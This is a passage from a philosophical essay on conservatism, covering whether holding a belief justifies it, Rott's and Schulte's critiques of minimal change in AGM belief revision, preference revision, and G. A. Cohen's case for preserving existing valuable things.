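The same numbers also answer the boost objection. Suppose the person believes p if and only if a certain book states it, and that the book would state p with probability 0.8 if p were true and 0.4 if it were false. If she remembers that the book stated p, she should give p a probability of 2/3. Taking her belief into account as well doesn't change this, because anyone who knows what the book stated already knows what she would believe. If she has forgotten the book, her belief alone can raise the probability from 1/2 to 2/3. So her belief can replace lost evidence without adding to evidence she still has. As one answer to the objection, McGrath similarly proposes that a belief supports itself only when the person lacks special information about her past evidence. The resulting principle applies mainly to long-stored memories.

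Many philosophers would say that the Bayesian example is not conservatism. In Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation* (2016), an online symposium on a book by the philosopher Ted Poston, Georgi Gardiner notes that Christensen and Richard Fumerton warn against confusing conservatism with a "spurious" version. In the spurious version, a person supports her belief by citing her track record or other evidence that her beliefs are reliable. The Bayesian example fits that description. A stranger who knew the two chances could also use the person's belief as evidence and arrive at the same 2/3.

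At least one conservative, William Lycan, also asks for reliability. In 1988 he proposed that people may accept the beliefs that perception and memory spontaneously produce in them, because these seem true. He saw that this would also allow "wild" beliefs, such as superstitions, so he required a spontaneous belief to be consistent with the explanatory beliefs a person is already justified in holding. For full justification, she also needs some idea of how the belief arose, and that idea must imply that the mechanism is reliable. Vahid suspects that even ordinary perceptual and memory beliefs would often fail these tests.

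If a belief's justification depends on its reliability, the number of beliefs a person gives up is a poor measure of how much justification she loses. Suppose she can restore consistency by giving up either one belief that she would hardly have formed if it were false, or two that she formed on a whim. She loses less justification by giving up the two.

A conservative could reply that 0.8 and 0.4 are also things the person believes. To check them she would need other beliefs, and eventually she would rely on some she hadn't checked. Coren (2018), in *Epistemic conservatism and bare beliefs*, makes a related point about Bayesians, who keep certain conditional degrees of belief fixed when they learn something new and so seem to rely on conservatism. But someone can hold a number fixed while calculating without claiming that holding it makes it more likely to be right. The reply shows again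 that inquiry has to start somewhere, but it has the same gap as step 7.

Vahid considers an argument that would close the gap by connecting belief with truth, based on the philosopher Donald Davidson's account of how someone could interpret a stranger's language. The interpreter has to work out what the stranger means and what he believes at the same time. Davidson thought she could do this only by charity, which means taking him to be right wherever that is plausible. If charity governs all attributions of belief, the mere fact that someone believes something might create some presumption that the belief is rational. But the interpreter relies on her own beliefs to judge what is right, so charity more obviously ensures that the two agree than that their beliefs are true. Vahid thinks the resulting justification is very weak, which would be enough for Chisholm but not for most conservatives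 who make stronger claims.

### Beliefs with nothing behind them

Matthew Frise raises a problem for beliefs that have only themselves for support. Philosophers distinguish between having justification for a belief and holding the belief because of that justification. A juror might have excellent evidence of guilt yet believe the accused guilty only because she dislikes his face. On most accounts, holding a belief because of its justification requires the justification to help cause the belief. A belief cannot cause itself at the time it exists, so Frise argues that the beliefs generation conservatism is supposed to justify would fail this requirement.

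McCain has published a reply to Frise, whose objection is especially pressing for him. According to Syndicate's *A Theory of Evidence and Well-Founded Belief*, a symposium on his 2014 book, McCain holds that a belief is well founded only if the person's evidence directly causes it. The difficulty seems smaller for old beliefs, since believing something yesterday can help cause a person to believe it today. It is greatest for newly formed beliefs, where generation conservatism goes beyond perseverance conservatism.

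Poston limits conservatism to cases in which a person has no evidence for or against what she believes, which he calls "empty symmetrical evidence". The Jones case doesn't count against his view, because the detective has evidence on both sides, even though it balances. Poston's main examples are beliefs so basic that any argument for them would be circular, such as the belief that memory or induction is reliable. The argument from the lack of an outside standpoint is also most persuasive for these beliefs. In *Is There an 'I' in Epistemology?* (2012), he supports conservatism by arguing that the goal of believing truths depends on a person's own perspective.

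In the symposium on Poston's book, Ian Schnee objects that this restriction is ad hoc. Poston defends conservatism partly by observing that people always rely on what they already believe, but they do this just as much when they have evidence. Schnee also points out that someone with no evidence for a proposition has none for its denial, so believing the denial would be equally justified. He imagines a mathematician who believes a theorem without any proof, testing or even intuition. On Poston's view, she could correctly say that she is justified in believing it just because she believes it.

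Poston answers that remarks of this kind are inappropriate in conversation but not false, because one speaker's belief in a theorem is irrelevant when people are discussing whether it is true. Schnee finds this answer damaging, because if the belief is irrelevant to whether the theorem is true, it is hard to see how it could justify believing the theorem. Gardiner adds that the mathematician's remark seems just as bad when she only thinks it to herself, where no rules of conversation apply.

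Poston himself raises another odd result of his restriction. Suppose a woman believes something without any evidence and then finds weak evidence for it. Her evidence is no longer empty, so she loses the justification that came from believing, and the new evidence may be too weak to replace it. Poston replies that favourable evidence can lower a person's justification on Bayesian principles too. In a concrete version of his abstract example, someone thinks it is a law of nature that all swans are white, infers that all swans are white or black, and then sees a black one. The black swan fits her conclusion but refutes the law she inferred it from. Gardiner grants that favourable evidence can lower justification, but only because it undermines the original grounds. On Poston's view, any sufficiently weak evidence would do so.

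Gardiner also doubts that evidence can be both empty and symmetrical. She asked Poston about a coin she had tossed and pocketed without looking. He said the case would not qualify, because she would still have relevant evidence. She then considers a woman who knows nothing of Chinese geography and believes that China has 18 provinces. Such an exact guess is very likely wrong, so the case is not symmetrical. If the woman believes only that there are between 14 and 26, she might well be right, but her position is then much like Gardiner's with the coin. Anyone who can tell that the chances are roughly even seems to have some evidence about them.

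Coren thinks nobody can properly test generation conservatism. Testing whether believing something is enough to give it some justification would require considering a "bare belief", one with no support from the person's memories or from anything else she thinks. He discusses someone who comes to believe, after hypnosis or a bang on the head, that the number of stars in the universe is prime. Coren can imagine guessing this or wanting it to be true, but he cannot imagine believing it with no supporting reasons. He concludes that bare beliefs are practically inconceivable for human beings, though not self-contradictory.

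Vahid replies that brain injuries can produce beliefs directly. He also argues that a person needs other beliefs to have the idea of a prime number, so she cannot believe that the number of stars is prime without them. But a conservative claims only that the belief can be justified without their support. Coren's demand for a bare belief may also be unnecessary. People can test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. Jones just before he makes up his mind differs in only one way from Jones just after, and his case against Lefty seems no better afterwards.

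### Whose beliefs deserve the presumption

Two people could have very different beliefs and habits of thought that are equally coherent. Generation conservatism seems to justify both people's beliefs. White and Podgorski object that this makes it arbitrary for either person to prefer her own. If both systems are equally rational, she could just as well adopt the other one.

Thomas Dabay, another contributor to the Syndicate symposium on Poston, thinks a conservative has three ways to respond to a rival system, all of them bad. She can reassert her own system, which is dogmatic. She can find further support for it, but then conservatism has not settled the matter. Or she can admit that neither system is better and accept scepticism.

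A permissivist would see no problem with both people being rational. Gardiner adds that justification is only one of the things that make beliefs good, and that others, such as knowledge, also require a connection with reality. So two systems could be equally justified without being equally good. This may reassure a philosopher comparing the two systems, but the two people still have no way to decide between them.

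Christensen (2000) objects to conservatism on more general grounds. He holds that the fact that a person's present opinions are hers gives them no special status in determining what it is rational for her to believe. The device that replaces an amateur's beliefs about fish with an ichthyologist's was meant to illustrate this. His argument also counts against conditionalisation, the standard Bayesian rule that when a person learns something, her new probabilities should be those she previously assigned on the condition that it was true. Many people who have no sympathy for conservatism would be reluctant to give up this rule.

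Brian Hedden defends a related view, time-slice rationality, which holds that what a person ought to believe at a given time depends only on her mental states at that time, and that her past beliefs have no more authority over her than other people's beliefs do. This rules out keeping a belief merely because one had it yesterday. It less clearly rules out generation conservatism, since the belief that supposedly does the justifying is a present state. Declan Smithies, who also thinks that justification depends only on present mental states, uses generation conservatism to explain how a person's belief can be justified after she has forgotten her evidence for it.

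McGrath answers the charge of partiality with a principle he takes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, that people may presume any belief is well formed and well maintained unless they have reason to doubt it. On this account, the amateur's belief deserves trust because it is a belief, no matter whose it is.

McGrath's answer meets Christensen's objection, but it makes the presumption much less useful for defending one's own beliefs. Suppose the amateur believes that scrod is a species of fish and discovers that the ichthyologist believes it is not. The presumption favors both beliefs, so it gives him no reason to prefer his own. McGrath points out that the amateur can still rely on his own belief without drawing any inference, whereas he must be aware of the ichthyologist's belief before he can rely on it. But this difference hardly helps him once he knows what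 she thinks.

Holtrop's recent defence, *Epistemic Conservatism beyond mere belief* (2025), also starts from trust. Holtrop denies that conservatives need bare beliefs. He would judge their view by how well it fits people's deep-seated intuitions about holding beliefs, and he traces a belief's standing to the person's cognitive faculties as a whole. If people generally trust those faculties, including their ability to recognise defeaters, they should also give some credit to the beliefs those faculties produce. This is an attractive account of the teacher's belief about the treaty. She has read and talked about history for decades, and she would probably have noticed by now if the date were wrong.

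But general trust does not support every belief equally. A man may reasonably trust his mind as a whole while knowing that he is very bad at remembering names. When he believes that the woman across the room is called Helen, he should judge that belief by his record with names. Other people also have memories and can recognise defeaters. If a friend whose memory is as good as the teacher's is equally sure that the treaty dates from 1658, trust in human faculties supports both dates, so the teacher will have to look it up.

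## Whether "change as little as possible" works as a rule

Someone who doubts that believing a thing helps to justify it can still try to repair her beliefs with as little change as possible. To follow that rule, she must be able to tell which of two changes is smaller. Logicians who study belief revision have tried to define "smaller" precisely, and their results suggest that this is much harder than it sounds.

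### How the AGM theory revises a belief set

A belief set in the AGM model includes every logical consequence of its sentences, so someone who believes that the museum is open is also committed to "the museum or the café is open" and countless other sentences she will never think about. Besides revising the set to fit new information, she can perform two simpler operations. Expansion adds a sentence and its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that the remaining ones no longer imply it.

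Logicians usually define revision as contraction followed by expansion, a rule named after the philosopher Isaac Levi. To accept that the museum is closed, a person first gives up enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply it is open, and then adds the belief that it is closed.

Contraction is the hard part because there are usually many ways to do it. In the model, a person considers the largest parts of her old belief set that don't imply the unwanted sentence. She picks the best of these, and if several are equally good, she keeps only what they have in common. An equivalent version of the theory ranks her beliefs by entrenchment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that more entrenched beliefs are more useful in inquiry or deliberation, so she should generally give up a single factual statement before a law of nature.

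The logician Adam Grove found a third version that is easier to picture. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The worlds that fit everything a person believes lie at the centre, and the others lie at various distances from it. When she learns something that conflicts with her beliefs, she comes to believe whatever holds in all the nearest worlds where the new information is true.

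Writers on the AGM theory of belief revision have often said that two maxims lie behind it. The first, a descendant of Quine's maxim, is that a person who accepts new information should change her old beliefs as little as possible. The second is that if she can do this in several ways, she should give up her least entrenched beliefs. Hans Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, calls both maxims dogmas. He admits that he had recited them himself, but argues that the AGM theory follows neither.

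### Why no revision is smaller than another

Suppose a visitor believes that the museum is open (p) and that the café next door is open (q). She then learns that the museum is closed. It seems obvious that she changes less by keeping her belief about the café than by dropping it too, but changes to all the consequences of her beliefs also have to be counted. The table lists every change to what she believes about the two places, treating logically equivalent sentences as one.

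| | She keeps "the café is open" | She drops "the café is open" |
|---|---|---|
| Old beliefs lost | the museum is open; both are open; if the café is open, so is the museum; both are open or both are closed | the same four, and also: the café is open; at least one is open |
| New beliefs gained | the museum is closed; at least one is closed; the museum is closed and the café is open; exactly one is open | the museum is closed; at least one is closed |

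If she drops her belief about the café, she loses two old beliefs that she could have kept. If she keeps it, she gains two new ones, such as "the museum is closed and the café is open", that she could have avoided. One change is smaller than another by set inclusion if the other includes all the same gains and losses and at least one more. By that test, neither change is smaller here.

Rott proves that when new information contradicts an old belief p, any two different revisions that accept not-p each make a change that the other avoids. Let r be a sentence that belongs to only one of them. The revision without r has lost "p or r", which the person used to believe because she believed p. The revision with r has gained "not-p and r".

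This leaves the first maxim with two readings, and both are bad. On the first, it permits every revision, since none is smaller than any other. On the second, the visitor must keep only what all the permitted revisions share, which is just the news about the museum and its consequences. She would forget her own address on hearing that the museum was closed. Rott calls such revisions amnesic.

The maxim still fails if we count the changes. In the table, both revisions involve eight changes, so the count doesn't decide between them. If the visitor also has no idea whether it will rain, there are more sentences to count. Keeping the belief that the café was open then means losing 48 beliefs and gaining 48, for a total of 96 changes, while dropping it means losing 60 and gaining 12, for a total of 72. By this count, she should drop the belief, although the news gave her no reason to doubt it.

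### When the less entrenched belief survives

Rott's other observation is about entrenchment. Suppose a woman who missed a party believes that Queenie went (q) and that Paul did not (not-p). She thinks Paul was ill, and she knows that he almost never goes to parties without Queenie. She ranks the possibilities from most to least plausible:

1. Queenie went without Paul.
2. Neither of them went.
3. Both of them went.
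4. Paul went without Queenie.

In the AGM theory, the further down this list she must go to find a case where a belief is false, the more entrenched that belief is. "Queenie went" is false in the second case. "If Queenie went, Paul didn't" is false only in the third, so the conditional is more entrenched.

Now she learns that Paul did go. Her two beliefs together imply that he didn't, so she has to give up at least one, and under the second maxim it should be "Queenie went". But only the third and fourth cases are still possible, and the third is more plausible, so she should conclude that both of them went. She should therefore keep "Queenie went" and give up the more entrenched belief, "if Queenie went, Paul didn't".

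Her reasoning makes sense. Her most entrenched belief about the party is "if Paul went, Queenie went", which is false only in the fourth case. Together with the news, this belief implies that Queenie was there. The maxim gives the wrong answer because it compares the two conflicting beliefs in isolation.

Rott proves that such pairs are common. There is always a pair of beliefs for which the maxim fails if the news is consistent and contradicts a belief above the lowest level of entrenchment, and the person retains something beyond the news and its consequences. The maxim does hold when the two beliefs together are equivalent to the denial of the news, and Rott leaves open whether someone could find a better, more global wording. The second observation is therefore less damaging than the first, because the woman's ranking still determines what she should believe, though she has to use all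 of it.

### Four defences of minimal change

Rott considers four defenses of the maxims. One is that they were always meant for contraction. A person who contracts her beliefs only removes some, so the change is smaller when she removes fewer, and Levi's rule seems to extend this to revision. Rott replies that it doesn't, because someone who removes fewer beliefs before adding the news ends up with more old beliefs but also more new ones, and nothing shows that the result is closer to where she started.

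Doyle (1991) points out in *Rational Belief Revision* that a rule of removing as little as possible would also give people new opinions. While the visitor believed that the museum was open, she was committed to both "the museum is open or it will rain" and "the museum is open or it won't rain". If she stops believing that the museum is open but keeps as much else as she can, she keeps one of these. When she then adds that the museum is closed, she must conclude either that it will rain or that it won't. The same happens with every other question, so the rule would leave her with an opinion about everything.

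The AGM theory has a further safeguard against needless loss of beliefs, called recovery. If a person removes a belief and then adds it back, she must regain everything she believed before. Rott objects that amnesic revisions satisfy recovery too, and that it has no effect on revisions made by Levi's rule. Recovery can also give bad results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source tells him that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery would make him believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

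Defenders can also appeal to theorems showing that anyone whose revisions satisfy all the AGM postulates revises as if she were moving to the nearest worlds in some ordering, which sounds like minimal change. But when the news contradicts her beliefs, the postulates don't require her to keep any of them, and Rott doubts that a theorem could derive such a requirement from postulates that don't include it. He adds that nothing in the mathematics makes "nearest" mean "most similar", since one could reverse the ordering and speak of the farthest worlds instead. A person who treats equally near worlds alike also keeps only the beliefs that are true in all of them. If every world that conflicts with her beliefs is equally far away, any news that contradicts them makes her give up every belief that doesn't follow from the news.

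The third defence is that the AGM theory describes a person's state of mind too simply. If her ranking of possible worlds counts as part of that state, a minimal change can mean the smallest adjustment to the ranking. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier and Rott himself developed this idea. When the person learns something, the highest-ranked worlds where it is true move to the top, and all the others keep their old order.

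This makes minimal change precise, but it works badly when she learns several things in a row. In an example from the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, someone who knows nothing about Fred hears that he is a bird, then that he is red, and then that he is not a bird after all. She stops believing that he is red, although nobody has said anything else about his colour. When she heard that he was red, she moved only the worlds where he is a red bird to the centre. Among the worlds where he isn't a bird, she never ranked those where he is red above the others.

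Rott also gives a case in which the rule preserves a belief for too long. A woman believes that Barney is French or Flemish. She then hears that he is not French, and later that he is not Flemish. Under the rule, she keeps her original belief and concludes that he is French, which contradicts the first thing she was told. This happens because the rule always gives new information the lowest level of entrenchment, so she gives it up first in the next conflict. The rule is conservative in that it protects older beliefs against newer ones, but it gives her no reason to think the older ones are better.

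The last defence is that only true beliefs are worth keeping, so a person should try to lose as few true beliefs as possible. Suppose the museum is closed and the town has 400 street lamps, but the visitor doesn't know how many there are. While she believed the museum was open, she was committed to "the museum is open or the town has 400 street lamps", which is true. Once she learns that the museum is closed, she can keep this truth only by believing that there are 400 lamps. The same goes for every other fact she doesn't know.

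Rott proves that a person can minimise her loss of truths only by having an opinion on every question, and that nobody short of omniscience can correct a mistaken belief without losing some truth. This weakens the argument that someone whose beliefs are mostly true should discard as few as possible. A sensible person would rightly answer that the truth about the museum and the street lamps was never worth having, but she would then be judging losses by their importance rather than their number.

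Rott argues that minimal change is not what motivates the AGM theory, which is a narrower conclusion than his title might suggest. He takes no position on whether people ought to be conservative. His first observation also depends on treating every consequence of a belief as another belief.

### Where minimal change does work

Schulte (2001), in *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle*, develops a weaker notion of minimal change that survives Rott's attack. He treats gains and losses of belief as two separate costs. A revision is Pareto-minimal if no other way of accepting the news avoids some of its gains or losses without incurring new ones. (The name comes from economics, where an outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody doing worse.)

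Schulte proves that a revision is Pareto-minimal exactly when it meets three conditions:

- The revised beliefs include the news.
- Everything in them follows from the old beliefs together with the news.
- If the person already believed the news, she changes nothing.

Suppose the visitor believes only that if the museum is closed, the café is closed too, and then learns that the museum is closed. She can keep her old belief and conclude that the café is closed, or she can drop it and draw no conclusion about the café. The first option adds a belief and the second loses one, so both are Pareto-minimal. AGM theory requires the first. Concluding that it will rain would not be Pareto-minimal, because that doesn't follow from anything she believed or learnt.

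This notion helps a person least when she most needs help, namely when the news contradicts her old beliefs. Her old beliefs and the news then jointly imply every sentence, so the second condition rules nothing out. Any revision that accepts the news is Pareto-minimal, even one that leaves her believing a contradiction. Requiring consistency excludes contradictory revisions but still allows every other revision that accepts the news.

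Schulte gets a better result for belief bases. A belief base contains only the beliefs a person holds in their own right, not all the consequences of those beliefs. If the visitor's base consists of "the museum is open" and "the café is open", she should replace the first and keep the second, as common sense suggests. In general, a Pareto-minimal and consistent revision of a base removes just enough to make room for the news and adds nothing but the news.

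The drawback is that a small change to a base can greatly change what someone thinks. Schulte mentions a physicist who knows the equation that governs a system but not its starting point. One measurement adds a single sentence to her base but lets her predict what the system will do at every future time.

The choice of which beliefs to include in the base can also matter more than minimality. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the belief about Ms Smith in its own right. Bob infers it from a basic belief that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. They now disagree,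 although each has made the smallest possible change to his base.

Even with a fixed base, there can be several minimal revisions. Suppose Dana believes that Ann, Ben and Carl all came to a meeting, and then learns that Ann stays away whenever Ben or Carl is there. Dana can give up her belief about Ann, or her beliefs about both Ben and Carl. Both revisions are Pareto-minimal, since neither set of losses includes the other. The rule forbids giving up all three beliefs, but it doesn't determine which of these two revisions Dana should make.

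### Is it better to believe more?

Doyle thinks the reasons for keeping beliefs are economic. Logic requires consistent beliefs and sound inferences, and a person can meet both standards after throwing most of her beliefs away. She has reason to keep them because they are useful and took effort to acquire. But if this is the reason, he argues, she should weigh all the advantages and disadvantages of each possible revision and choose the one she most prefers.

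Doyle shows that such a person need not follow the AGM theory. If she can rank belief states however she likes, her choices are certain to satisfy only three of its eight postulates for contraction. They satisfy all eight if she always considers a stronger consistent set of beliefs at least as good as a weaker one. He concludes that the AGM theory assumes that believing more is always better.

To show that this assumption can be false, he cites Winston Smith, the hero of Orwell's *1984*, who would be safer if he didn't know certain facts about his world. He also cites people who discover that their spouse is unfaithful but lack the evidence they would need to act on it. Someone who rejects practical reasons for belief will not count these as reasons to stop believing something, but then she cannot defend the AGM assumption on the grounds that beliefs are useful.

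Doyle's complaint about ties doesn't depend on these examples. If two beliefs are equally entrenched and one must be given up, the AGM theory requires a person to give up both. She then loses a belief she could have kept, which is odd for a theory supposedly based on avoiding needless losses. Doyle would let her pick one. That seems reasonable for someone choosing between two equally good jobs, but less so for Detective Jones choosing between two suspects.

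### Revising preferences

Minimal change looks more promising for preferences, because there are fewer things to count. Three options give only three comparisons, with no endless list of consequences. Grüne-Yanoff imagines a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After trying the food again, she comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one, without changing her mind about any facts. To keep her preferences transitive, she has to change at least one other comparison. Grüne-Yanoff uses the case to compare two models of how she should revise her preferences.

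In the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's AGM-style model, the diner's preferences are a set of pairs. When she adopts a new preference, she moves to the consistent ranking that changes the fewest pairs, and she can mark some preferences as ones to change last. Three rankings put the Chinese restaurant above the Afghan one. Two of them reverse two of her old comparisons and the third reverses all three, so the model rules out the third and leaves the other two tied. Those two put different restaurants first, so the diner is in the same position as the job seeker.

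The philosopher Richard Bradley's model is Bayesian. It gives each possibility a probability and a number for how desirable it is. When the desirability of some possibilities changes, the model works out what this means for anything that depends on them. If her beliefs stay the same, the rule is

new value of X = old value of X + the sum, over all the possibilities, of (change in the possibility's value × its probability given X).

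Suppose the diner's friend Sam is choosing the restaurant and is equally likely to pick the Afghan or the Chinese one. If the Chinese restaurant goes up by 4 points and nothing else changes, dinner with Sam goes up by 4 × 0.5 = 2 points.

Bradley's model also makes a conservative assumption, which is that the diner's preferences given a particular possibility stay the same, such as what she would like to order if they end up at the Chinese restaurant. But this doesn't help her rank the restaurants, because she has to supply their new values before the calculation can start, so all three rankings are still open to her. Grüne-Yanoff blames this on the lack of a rule favouring the ranking most similar to her old one. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, agree that Bradley's assumption is less restrictive than such a rule, and add that the rule would be difficult to build into his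 model.

Grüne-Yanoff tries two ways of measuring how much preferences change. One counts the options whose desirability changes, and the other adds up how far the desirabilities move. He tests both on someone who ranks four options A, B, C, D, with equal gaps in desirability between them, and then comes to prefer C to A. Twelve new rankings fit this change, and the table compares four of them.

| New ranking, best first | Comparisons reversed | Options moved | Total movement in desirability |
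|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B, D | 2 | 1 | 2/5 |
| B, C, A, D | 2 | 1 | 2/5 |
| C, B, A, D | 3 | 2 | 2/5 |
| B, C, D, A | 3 | 1 | 3/5 |

Each Bayesian measure allows a ranking that the other excludes. Only the top two rankings score best on both measures, and these also reverse the fewest comparisons. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that counting comparisons is the right measure and that Hansson's model is a better guide in such cases. But this assumes that the number of reversed comparisons determines how much is lost in a revision, so his reasons for conservatism have to support that assumption.

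He gives three reasons. Revising preferences takes effort, both to work out what has to change and to live by the result. Preferences also store the results of past reasoning that a person may have forgotten. And people need fairly stable preferences to carry out long-term plans and to remain recognisably themselves. Strohmaier and Messerli observe that these reasons make most sense if preferences are real mental states. If talk of preferences merely describes how people behave, there is nothing in the mind that would take effort to change.

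These are decent reasons not to change preferences needlessly, but they don't show that each comparison should count equally. Grüne-Yanoff himself mentions addictions as preferences that are very hard to give up. His favourite lunch place has 23 dishes, which makes 253 pairwise comparisons, and he could probably reverse dozens of them with less effort than a smoker needs to stop preferring a cigarette after lunch. A preference formed over months of thought reflects more reasoning than a whim does, and a preference for living by the sea may affect more of a person's plans than all their preferences among soups. So his reasons favour protecting the preferences that matter most, which can mean changing a larger number of minor ones.

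He also accepts that a person's preference loses its protection if her reasons against it are at least as good as her reasons for it. Suppose the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have Pakistani chefs and serve similar food. If the diner now prefers the Chinese restaurant to one of them, she has reason to prefer it to the other as well. She may then be right to reverse all three comparisons, but Hansson's model rules out the resulting ranking. Grüne-Yanoff admits that reasons of this kind are hard to represent in the model.

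His last case suggests that people with fewer preferences can make smaller repairs. Two diners both prefer the Afghan restaurant and the Chinese restaurant to the Bangladeshi one. The second diner also prefers the Afghan restaurant to the Chinese one, while the first has never compared them. Both then come to prefer the Bangladeshi restaurant to the Afghan one. The first diner can reverse that comparison and change nothing else, provided she doesn't have to adopt every preference her others imply. The second must also change one of her other two comparisons, and either change would be equally small. As with belief bases, minimal change is a clearer guide when implied attitudes don't count.

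### Where the ordering comes from

In all these cases, as in the job seeker's, minimality leaves more than one possible revision. Choosing among them requires a further criterion, such as a ranking of worlds, an order of entrenchment or a list of preferences to protect. A defender of small repairs then has to justify that criterion.

Rott notes that logicians generally call one belief more entrenched than another if a person would keep the first and drop the second on learning that they are not both true. If that is all entrenchment means, telling her to give up the less entrenched belief is telling her to do what she would do anyway. If it means explanatory power instead, the advice has content, but then she should keep a law of nature because it explains a lot, not because she already believes it. Someone who had never believed it would have the same reason to prefer it.

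She may also have several orderings to combine. Doyle lists some reasons people give for favouring one belief over another: it is more specific, more recent, longer held, more probable or from a better authority. These can conflict, and recency and long standing are direct opposites. He and the computer scientist Michael Wellman adapted the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to prove that, when there are more than two options, no method of combining such partial rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. One of these conditions is that no single criterion should always override the others.

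A person can escape the theorem by ranking all her beliefs in one strict order, but that can produce very bad repairs. Doyle imagines 1,001 beliefs of roughly equal value, each ranked slightly above the one before. If she has to give up either the top belief or the other thousand, and she chooses by the highest-ranked belief she can keep, she will discard the thousand.

Orderings also don't have to produce small repairs. Someone who ranks a simple general principle above all her particular opinions will give up dozens of those opinions if they conflict with it, while someone with the reverse ranking will give up the principle instead. Both can satisfy every AGM postulate.

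## Preserving valuable things that already exist

People who rank what they have by how reluctant they are to lose it must decide whether the fact that something already exists counts in its favour. Cohen's value conservatism implies that it does for valuable things in the world, such as paintings and colleges.

On this principle, people have more reason to keep a valuable thing than its value alone would give them, so it can be right to keep it even when replacing it would leave more value in the world. Cohen accepted this loss of value and called conservatism "an expensive taste".

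This bias towards existing things is not absolute, so a large enough gain justifies replacing something valuable. It also covers only things that have value, so an unjust law is not worth keeping just because it is old. If a fine country house depends on servants who work for nothing, a conservative of Cohen's kind has a reason to preserve the house but not the unpaid labour.

Cohen declined to say how much weight the bias should have. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes Cohen's remark that philosophers care more about which ingredients go into a cake than about their proportions. Harry replies that the relative value of things is also a philosophical question, and that people need the answer when they act. In the discussion below the post, the philosopher Tom Hurka says that Cohen conflated two claims. According to Hurka, philosophers do compare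 values in general terms, but they may be no better than anyone else at comparing them exactly. Even if Hurka is right, Cohen tells a parish choosing between its old carved screen and a finer new one only that the old screen has something extra in its favour.

### Particular things, personal things and the given

Cohen illustrated his main concern, the value of particular things, with two paintings. He thought that an owner who would happily swap a Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso values only the beauty that the Tintoretto contains. She could sensibly decide to value the picture until a better one turns up, but she could not decide to cherish it only until then, although she could predict that she would stop cherishing it at that point.

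Cohen meant this to apply even to people with no personal stake. When a teenager is expecting a baby, an outsider may think it would have been better if she had waited and had a different child later. Once her son is born, Cohen thought, even the outsider should be glad that he exists. According to Sass, Cohen similarly held that All Souls, his Oxford college, could rightly refuse some changes to its rather insular traditions, even if those changes would bring it into line with modern research universities.

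A thing can also matter because of its relation to one person. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) discusses Cohen's example of his favourite pencil eraser, which Cohen did not think especially valuable. His relation to the eraser gave him a reason to keep it that nobody else had. If it had belonged to a stranger, he would presumably not have cared about keeping it.

Cohen's remaining idea is that people should accept some things as given. He found the wish for "universal mastery over everything" repugnant, and at the limit insane. His example is a man who gradually replaces the fleshy parts of his body with artificial ones. Someone could object to his treating everything about himself as material for improvement without thinking that any particular part is irreplaceable. But this idea needs limits too, because a woman who has a hip replaced so that she can walk is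 hardly seeking universal mastery.

### From "this is valuable" to "keep this one"

Cohen's argument about particular things runs roughly as follows:

1. Anything with intrinsic value (value in itself, apart from its uses) is worth cherishing.
2. Nobody regards a thing as worth cherishing if she thinks there is no reason to regret its destruction as such.
3. Someone who cares only about how much value there is never has reason to regret a thing's destruction as such, because she loses nothing she cares about if something equally good replaces it.
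4. So it is right to be biased in favour of valuable things that exist.

Step 3 is true by definition, and step 2 is plausible. Step 1 means only that every valuable thing merits being cherished, not that everyone must cherish all of them, which would be impossible.

A utilitarian can reject even that by explaining the reactions Cohen describes as attachment, without any general principle about valuable things. On her view, people cherish their spouses, their children and the paintings they have lived with because they are attached to them. A husband who would refuse to exchange his wife for a better one shows that he loves her, but not that everything valuable deserves the same loyalty. The utilitarian can still be glad that people form attachments, since they make life better. She may compare them to a false belief that makes someone happy, which is good to have even though nothing justifies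 it.

A utilitarian can advise against burning Bob's Tintoretto, because Bob would be worse off without it. She and Cohen disagree when nobody is attached to the thing. Suppose a carved screen stands in a sealed crypt and everyone who ever saw it is dead. Builders could break it up and use the oak to make a slightly finer one. Cohen would count destroying the old screen against the plan, but the utilitarian would not. Examples about spouses and children cannot settle this disagreement, because somebody is nearly always attached to a spouse or child.

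Even if step 1 is true, step 4 does not follow. The earlier steps support a reason to regret losing the old screen. To favour keeping it, Cohen needs this reason to be stronger than the reason to regret that the finer screen never existed. Quigley illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. A painter called Jill cares about particular works of art, not the total amount of beauty in the world, but the works that interest her are the ones she is going to paint. She might even destroy one of her pictures to make a new one that she knows will be less good. So a person can care about valuable things, rather than value in the abstract, without being a conservative. Cohen discussed a similar example from Anca Gheaus and recognised it as a serious difficulty.

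In *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022), the philosopher O'Brien looks for a case that isolates the badness of destruction. Quigley describes the case as a choice between two possible histories of the universe. In the first, a valuable thing exists until a certain moment and then perishes. In the second, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts indefinitely. Since the past and the future are both endless, the thing exists for equally long in each. The person choosing will live alongside it either way, because it perishes just after she loses consciousness in the first history and appears just before she becomes conscious in the second. If she prefers the second, she seems to mind destruction as such.

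Quigley grants that this isolates the intuition, but doubts the intuition is strong. Cohen said everyone sane is conservative to some degree, but a person who doesn't care which of these histories is real does not seem insane. The case gives Cohen some support, but much less than the Tintoretto case appeared to.

### What a thing's history adds

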